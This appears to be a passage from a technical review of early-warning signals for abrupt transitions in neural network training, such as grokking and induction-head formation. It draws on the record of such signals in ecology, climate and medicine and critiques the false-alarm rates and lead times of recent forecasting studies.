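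**Momentum.** Raising momentum can increase both autocorrelation and variance, the classic signs of slowing down, even as recovery gets faster. With momentum b, the lag-1 autocorrelation of a weight is 1 − rh/(1 + b). At rh = 0.001, raising b from 0 to 0.9 shortens the relaxation time from 1,000 steps to 89. The autocorrelation still rises from 0.9990 to 0.9995 and the variance grows tenfold, because momentum smooths the path of the weights and enlarges their swings. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in systems with inertia, where damping can either strengthen or obscure the rise in autocorrelation. Researchers seldom change momentum during a run, so this matters most when they compare runs with different settings.

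With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, weight decay acts over about 10,000 steps, so it can keep moving the resting state throughout a long plateau. It also changes the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal values to a standard size. If the weights halve, each step becomes twice as large relative to them.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, divided the learning rate by the size of the weights and matched this ratio, the effective learning rate, between runs with very different schedules. For a model with 124 million weights, the loss curves differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 for runs with different random seeds. The effective learning rate can therefore change during a run even if the nominal rate is constant.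 If the weights grow, the effective rate falls, and this alone may slow recovery. The study measured average losses, and fluctuations may not follow the same rule.

**Data.** A new data mixture moves the minimum of the loss and changes how much batches differ. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) describes a similar problem with satellite records, where newer, less noisy sensors can raise the autocorrelation even if the ecosystem hasn't changed. Suppose differences between batches make up 90% of a logged loss's variance, and the rest is jitter with an autocorrelation of 0.99. If more uniform data cuts the variance from batch differences to a third, the autocorrelation of the logged loss rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

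Howe found that a probe that had seemed to forecast grokking was largely detecting the changes to the training procedure.

### Windows, drift and detrending

A sliding window works only if it is much longer than the relaxation time and much shorter than the time over which conditions change.

The relative error of a variance estimate is about √(2τ/T), where τ is the relaxation time and T is the window length, both in steps. For a direction that relaxes in 10,000 steps, a window of 100,000 steps gives an error of about 45%, and reducing the error to 10% takes a window of 2 million steps. Conditions would have to stay nearly constant throughout the window. Even the slowest SCAN runs in Xu's experiments grokked after about 115,000 steps, which is too short for a usable window.

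A shorter window of 1,000 steps captures only about 3% of this direction's variance, because the weight stays close to its average within the window. The variance measured in such a short window is about r²v times a sixth of the window's length. This doesn't depend on the relaxation time, so the measured variance would stay level however much the recovery slowed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* points out that chance can also mislead, because one random excursion can fill much of a window and raise both statistics.

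Drift that detrending fails to remove can create autocorrelation. For example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a true autocorrelation of zero. If its mean drifts steadily by 2 across the window, the measured autocorrelation is 0.25 and the variance is 1.33. If the drift speeds up to 6 per window, they rise to 0.75 and 4. A network whose weights move faster and faster before a transition could therefore show both warning signs even if its recovery does not slow.

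Removing too much of the slow drift also removes the signal. If a direction relaxes in 1,000 steps and a researcher subtracts a 100-step moving average, less than 2% of the variance remains. As with the short window, the remaining variance no longer depends on how fast the direction recovers.

Loss spikes also interfere with the trend test. In the simulations of *Measuring tropical rainforest resilience under non-Gaussian disturbances* (2023), sudden jumps in the noise made straight-line slopes misleading, while Kendall's tau still detected real declines. The interquartile range, which ignores extreme values, did slightly better than the standard deviation.

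### What other sciences have found

Climate scientists have studied changing noise in most detail. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, consider noise in which each disturbance tends to resemble the one before. In their model, a system with a recovery rate of 0.1 and noise whose correlation decays at a rate of 0.2 has exactly the same variance and autocorrelation as a system with the two rates swapped. Neither statistic can therefore show whether the system's recovery or the noise's decay has slowed. Noise that becomes more persistent causes false alarms, and noise that becomes less persistent can hide a real slowdown.

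They solve this by fitting both rates at once, using either the autocorrelation at several lags or the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. This requires knowing which process is slower, and they assume the noise has the shorter memory. They applied the methods to a climate simulation of the end of the African Humid Period, a wetter era in northern Africa, and found a real loss of stability after ruling out changes in the noise.

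This approach might suit neural networks fairly well. In flat directions, a momentum of 0.9 has nearly the same effect as giving independent gradient noise a memory of about ten steps. Unlike a climate scientist, a researcher training a network knows that memory in advance. But Morr and Boers's model covers only positively correlated noise, and going through shuffled examples once per epoch produces negatively correlated noise, which cancels itself out.

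Fluctuations also can't keep up with a system whose recovery is slowing quickly. *Biochemical feedback and its application to immune cells II* (Byrd, Erez and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that a system starts to lag once its relaxation time grows by about one step per step. If rh falls steadily from 0.01 to zero over 10,000 steps, the lag begins about 1,000 steps before the bifurcation, when the relaxation time has reached 1,000 steps. The steepest part of the expected rise would then never appear in the data.

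Some systems show the opposite signs before they switch, which is called **critical speeding up**. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and slowly shrank its territory. This narrowed the valley around the stable population without making it shallower, so a smaller drop could take the population below the threshold. Across 5,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, yet no population survived past time 871. If the valley also gets deeper, the same signs are a false alarm. A valley can also narrow as the system approaches a bifurcation, and the speeding up and slowing down may then cancel and leave no trend.

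*Critical speed-up vs critical slow-down* (2011) reports a similar effect in a model of stick-slip motion, the jerky sliding seen in earthquakes. The memory of the fluctuations shrank slowly until the slip. Progressive sharpening in a network has the same signature if rh stays below 1 and the noise is constant. A rising learning rate also lowers the autocorrelation but raises the variance, so measuring both statistics can distinguish the two cases.

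Variance and recovery time can also grow when no bifurcation is near. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows this for systems in which one variable affects another much more strongly than the other affects it. Plain gradient descent avoids the problem because the Hessian is symmetric, so any two parameters affect each other equally. Adam's rescaled Hessian isn't symmetric, as Bai and colleagues note, so Adam could produce these false signals.

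### Remedies and what they cost

The tests below are proposals. Earlier studies have precedents for parts of them, but none discussed here included a complete version carried out before a training transition.

The usual surrogate series are generated as if training conditions were constant, so they can't show the trends a schedule produces. A researcher could instead simulate the SGD update for directions of fixed curvature, using the run's actual learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. If the simulated series often show a trend as strong as the real one, the real trend is not evidence of lost stability. The simulation itself takes almost no compute; most of the compute goes to measuring the gradient noise at several checkpoints. The result is only as accurate as the assumed curvatures.

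A researcher could save the network at several points, continue training copies from each point with the same fixed learning rate and batch size, and compare fluctuations between the points. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also trains branches from checkpoints, but it changes the batch size and learning rate in each branch and checks whether the loss recovers within a fixed number of tokens.

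For early warnings, each copy of the network should inherit Adam's running averages from its checkpoint, and the researcher should discard data from the first few relaxation times. Training ten copies from each of 20 checkpoints for 3,000 steps each would take 600,000 steps, or 60 times the length of a 10,000-step run. Weight decay can still change the effective learning rate while a copy trains, so the researcher should also track the size of the weights. If a copy has to train for a long time, it may go through the transition before the measurement ends.

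**Pushing the weights and timing their return.** This test compares a pushed copy of the weights with an unpushed copy trained on the same batches. Most of the gradient noise cancels between the two, so the test needs far fewer steps than a window. After 1,000 steps, about 90% of the push remains if the relaxation time is 10,000 steps, and about 82% if it is 5,000. Running five pushed copies and one unpushed copy for 1,000 steps at each of 20 checkpoints would take 120,000 steps. Under plain SGD, dividing the recovery rate by the learning rate removes the effect of the schedule.

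In laser experiments by Marconi and colleagues, the average response was longest at the threshold power when kicks lasted 1 microsecond, but at 98% of that power when they lasted 2.5 microseconds. This shift occurred because the longer kick briefly changed the laser's operating conditions as well as displacing it. Responses near the threshold varied so much that the team had to average over many kicks.

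A push to a network should therefore be instantaneous, and small enough that doubling it doubles the response. Repeating it with several batch orders would average out differences in curvature between batches. With Adam, the pushed and unpushed copies should use the same step sizes, or the push will change the step sizes as well as the weights. The schedule should stay fixed during the test, because when the laser's power was rising, its recovery was slowest after the threshold.

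The hardest part is choosing the direction in which to push the weights. A researcher could let one run go through its transition, compare the weights before and after, and then push earlier checkpoints of the same run along that difference. This could show whether recovery slowed before the transition, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. The result might not carry over to a run with another seed, because that run may change along a different direction.

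## How often the warnings are right, and how early they come

A warning that detects a real loss of stability is still of little use if it also appears in runs where nothing happens, or if it comes too late. Ecologists, climate scientists and physicians have measured these errors, and their results are mostly discouraging. In neural networks, the forecasts whose errors have been measured best rely on the early formation of a known part of a mechanism, not on variance or autocorrelation.

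### The record in other sciences

Lowering an alarm's threshold detects more transitions but also raises more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* for three records: a simulated population driven to collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice core covering the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one approaching a fold and one stable, and simulated 500 series from each model. They then used Kendall's tau to test every series for rising variance.

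| Record | Measurements | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that sounded at random in 5% of series would detect 5% of collapses, so variance was nearly worthless as a warning in the last two rows. The test conditions were favourable, because the collapsing series came from a model with exactly the kind of bifurcation that the theory assumes. The trend test was part of the problem. When Boettiger and Hastings instead compared how well the two models fitted each series, they detected 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses at the same false-alarm rate.

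Early-warning statistics have often done worse on real records. Scheffer and colleagues cited rising variance before epileptic seizures as support for the theory. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, looked for such changes in 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients. They compared the four hours before each of 105 seizures with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see what chance would produce. Of 1,647 recording sites, 235 showed a larger difference in autocorrelation than chance would explain, and 190 did for variance, but at most of these sites the statistic was lower before seizures. Only two or three patients showed signs of slowing down, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Both statistics also followed a strong daily rhythm, which could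 imitate or hide a warning, much as a learning-rate schedule can in neural network training.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 total-density series met the team's criteria for a critical transition, although others changed abruptly. The team tested warning signs on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most of the signs did no better than chance, even though the team had chosen the detrending that worked best on the transitioning lakes.

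The climate evidence is disputed. Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts they examined. But *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) analysed an ice core covering the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of rapid climate changes during the last ice age, and ruled out a bifurcation as their cause. It concluded that noise probably triggered these events, which would make them very hard to predict. Other researchers have argued that a changing external condition caused them.

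The clearest successes come from systems that researchers pushed towards a known transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Carpenter and others gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached its critical point.

A recent method by Masuda fits both a straight line and a power law to the variance as a condition changes, and gives a warning when the power law fits much better at three settings in a row. It detected the approaching fold in all 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states. However, its estimates of the fold's position varied widely, and those made at the earliest warnings were much too close. The method used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 known values of the changing condition, whereas in a training run both the condition and its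 value are unknown.

Machine learning doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated phase transitions in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random series approaching a transition above a random series that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.94 on simulated vegetation and 0.97 on simulated sea ice, but its scores on abrupt shifts from four large climate models ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that many of those shifts may not have involved a critical point. Similarly, grokking is abrupt, but nobody has shown that a bifurcation immediately precedes it.

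### Rare transitions and selected records

Even an alarm with low error rates can be wrong most of the time if transitions are rare. Suppose a researcher divides a set of training logs into 1,000 windows, 10 of which precede a transition. An alarm that sounds in 80% of those 10 windows and 5% of the other 990 gives 8 true warnings and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its warnings are right. For half to be right, it could sound in no more than 0.8% of the other windows.

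The false-alarm rate per window also understates the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. If each of 100 independent windows has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run without a transition has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per window. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the requirement for them is less strict, but a threshold with a low false-alarm rate per window can still give a false alarm in almost every run.

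*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* is named after an error in a California trial. The prosecution showed that a randomly chosen innocent person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description, and the lower court treated this as proof of guilt, even though an innocent person might also match among millions of people. Similarly, a strong upward trend in variance may be rare in stable systems but still be weak evidence of an approaching transition if such transitions are even rarer.

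Choosing records because they contain a transition adds a separate bias. In the study, this bias made rising variance and autocorrelation more common before collapses that happened by chance. Fitting a model of an approaching fold to the 266 simulated populations that died out by chance gave no false evidence of a fold, but the study doesn't claim the method is immune to the bias.

Researchers can correct for this by keeping every run, including those in which no transition occurred. That is easy with small neural networks, which can be trained hundreds of times, but hard with ancient climates.

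The acceptable error rate depends on how people respond to the alarm. Boettiger and Hastings support a decision-theoretic approach, which weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed transition. An alarm that makes the training code save weights more often could be wrong nine times out of ten and still be worth having, but one that halts an expensive run would need to be right much more often.

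### How Howe scores a forecast

Howe's July 2026 study is the most complete attempt to measure these errors for training transitions. A forecaster can use only the log up to the current step and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the transition is credited with no lead time, and a run with no alarm counts as a miss. Howe dates each transition by when performance crosses a fixed level, having found that a single outlier late in training could shift a level set at half the run's maximum.

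Howe chooses thresholds that give a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on one set of runs, then tests them on others. Each set must contain at least five runs in which the transition never happens. That is a low minimum, because one false alarm in five runs is a rate of 20%.

The type of negative run matters as much as the number. Some networks fail to grok only because training stops too soon, so an alarm may be correct. Others have settled on a structure that prevents generalisation. Howe also trains networks that cannot acquire the ability at all, either because it wouldn't help them fit the data or because they lack a necessary part.

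Howe first applied these rules to 466 existing grokking runs on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on unseen seeds, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms among networks that had settled on the wrong structure. Howe then tested the forecasters on runs whose training procedure broke the usual link between weight size and grokking. An alarm based on weight size lost its entire lead. The combined forecaster also failed, because the measurements that had suppressed its false alarms depended on that link.

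A probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was prone to false alarms. When theNetwork's weights also had to be within a range fixed in advance, the warning came 12,400 steps ahead. On arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than others did just before grokking.

Another probe, which used the spectrum of the network's internal values and needed no labels, looked like the study's most impressive result in validation, where its lead was 34,200 steps. It then failed to meet the criteria for confirmation that Howe had written down in advance. It raised false alarms in new negative runs, and much of its apparent skill came from recognising the altered training procedure.

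### Forecasting induction heads

Howe's strongest results concern induction heads. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, an earlier attention head that carries information from each token to the next. Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as the warning.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. They learned to copy repeated passages between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Because the settings were identical, they could not explain why some runs learned earlier than others. That explanation remains possible for Notsawo and colleagues' early oscillations. Another 15 networks could not form induction heads, ten because their data contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer.

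Networks whose previous-token heads formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the previous-token head. The loss threshold was detecting a transition already under way. A high correlation between alarm times and transition times therefore doesn't show early warning unless the lead is also reported.

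Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval, which contained the transition in all 15 of the others. The interval was 300 steps wide, much narrower than the 1,750 steps that the transitions in these runs spanned. Howe then fixed the whole rule before training new networks. The interval contained the transition in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The six new negative runs produced no false alarms.

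The fixed lead did not hold under every change to the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and transition about 2.3 times longer. Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the transition, and replaced the rule with a predicted interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. The transition fell within this interval in all five runs of another blind test, at a new learning rate. However, the new interval is far wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, which would cover most of the transitions in the original experiment.

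The alarm had a more serious weakness in a harder language, which Howe designed so that the previous token helped with ordinary prediction. This made a previous-token head useful even without repeated passages, and the alarm went off falsely in all 10 runs that could not form induction heads. Requiring signs of copying at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs that succeeded. Howe had predicted the failure and fixed the combined rule beforehand, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been found afterwards.

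In the study, the suitable version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs that could not form induction heads. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence.

Public models provide evidence for the order of events but not for the forecasts. In the Pythia and OLMo families of language models, the previous-token head formed before copying did. But each configuration has only one public run, and all five Pythia configurations that Howe examined learned to copy after about 2.1 billion tokens, so there is no variation in timing to forecast.

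The study has one author, and I know of no independent replication, so its results need more caution than their precision suggests.

The experiments cover one ability, in two-layer networks small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository that Howe controls, which is better than no record but weaker than registration with an outside body. The method also requires knowing in advance which component precedes the ability, and for most abilities nobody knows this.

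The alarm is also not an early-warning statistic in the sense of critical slowing down. A previous-token head is part of the mechanism that an induction head uses, so its formation is a step towards the transition. Howe's results show that some training transitions are predictable, but not that the networks lose stability beforehand.

### The spectral-entropy forecast

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, released in April 2026, links its forecast of grokking to critical slowing down. It predicts the number of steps left before grokking from the gap between a network's spectral entropy and a threshold of about 0.609. Under the fitted law, that number is about 245,000 × gap^1.65.

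| Gap | Predicted steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5,490 |
| 0.05 | 1,750 |
| 0.025 | 560 |

The gap takes about 3,700 steps to shrink from 0.10 to 0.05, then only 1,750 more to close. The network therefore speeds up as it approaches the threshold. It might do this either near a fold or when leaving a saddle, so the law alone doesn't show that recovery slows.

The forecast is also less accurate than it appears from its headline error of about 4%, which is for predictions made immediately before grokking. The networks grokked after 14,360 steps on average and the entropy was measured every 200 steps, so always predicting grokking at the next measurement would have given an error of at most about 1.4% for a typical run. The 95% interval for a single forecast is about 6,000 steps either way, so when the law predicts grokking in 5,490 steps, the interval runs from the present to about 11,500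 steps ahead.

The claimed advance warning of 12,370 steps is counted from the point when a forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking time. Nobody can identify that point until the network has grokked. Knowing the average grokking time can be enough to meet this standard. In a separate set of five runs from the same study, guessing the group's average of 14,260 steps would have been within 20% of the true time for two runs from the first step.

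The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, but individual runs grokked at values from 0.584 to 0.654. If entropy falls steadily, as the study reports, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609, so the claim that every run crosses the threshold before grokking cannot hold for a fixed threshold of 0.609. The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which gives a warning when entropy falls by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. On a task that combines permutations, this rule gave advance warning in only 5 of 10 runs.

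The study also contains a clear false alarm. In a network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but the network did not grok within 80,000 steps.

### ILDR

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) proposes an alarm based on how a network groups examples internally. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is the average squared distance between class centres divided by the average squared spread within each class. It rises as examples with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

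On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking in all eight seeds, with an average lead of 950 steps. Golwala chose the threshold using one separate seed and kept it fixed, a reasonable safeguard. But the study includes no ordinary runs that fail to grok, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

The baselines are also too weak. Golwala compares ILDR with the size of the weights, which usually changes after grokking, and with a smoothed gradient, whose timing varied widely. ILDR uses labelled examples held out from training, so anyone who can compute it can also compute accuracy and loss on those examples. Golwala dates grokking to the step when held-out accuracy exceeds 95%. In another experiment with five seeds, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was already between 32% and 99% in four runs and 7% in the fifth. Guessing would give about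 1%. An alarm triggered at 5% held-out accuracy might have given nearly as much notice.

The lead also varies with the task and the amount of data. In single runs, it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining permutations. With 40% of the examples used for training, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it came at the same step. Golwala attributes this to generalisation following more quickly when there is more data. A simpler reason is that these networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm cannot sound before step 3,000, when it takes its baseline.

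Golwala also changed the learning rate or weight decay when the alarm sounded, and this sped up or delayed grokking. Weight decay is known to affect how long grokking is delayed, so the result doesn't show that the timing of the alarm mattered. Testing that would require making the same changes at other times.

The variance of ILDR probably rose 1,696-fold after grokking, mostly because ILDR itself had become much larger. Golwala reports a fall of that size and treats it as evidence of a phase transition. But the standard deviation went from 122% of the average to 62%, so a 1,696-fold fall in variance would mean that the average fell about 21-fold, when in fact it rises during grokking.

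### A fair test for variance or autocorrelation

A variance or autocorrelation alarm would need to pass a test at least as strict as Howe's. The following design would be feasible for small networks.

1. Define the transition by a fixed criterion that marks the start of the change. For grokking, this could be the first lasting rise of held-out accuracy above chance. A criterion of 95% or 99% would count part of the transition itself as lead time.
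2. Train many networks that go through the transition and many that cannot, with the same settings. For grokking, one option is to give the second group random labels, which a network can memorise but which leave it nothing to generalise.
3. Add negative runs designed to fool the alarm, with cuts in the learning rate, changes in batch size or noisier data.
4. Choose the measured quantity, window, detrending and threshold on one set of runs. Compute everything from past data only, then register the complete rule with an outside body.
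5. Apply the rule once to new seeds and to at least one new setting. Report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate per run and the distribution of lead times, including missed transitions.
6. Compare the alarm with simple alternatives that have the same false-alarm rate, such as thresholds on training loss, held-out loss and the size of the weights.

Testing the alarm takes a modest number of runs. If it does not go off in any of 59 negative runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5% for runs of that kind. If it detects 48 of 60 transitions, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%.

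Runs that never grok also show which statistics rise sharply anyway, as Xu's commutator defect does. Another check is to compare seeds at the same setting, because a warning that carries information about timing should come later in runs that change later.

An alarm could pass all of these tests for reasons unrelated to critical slowing down. To check whether critical slowing down explains the alarm's success, a researcher could perturb copies of the network at several points before the transition and time their recovery. If the alarm sounds but recovery doesn't slow as the transition approaches, the alarm may still be useful, but something other than a loss of stability must explain why it works.
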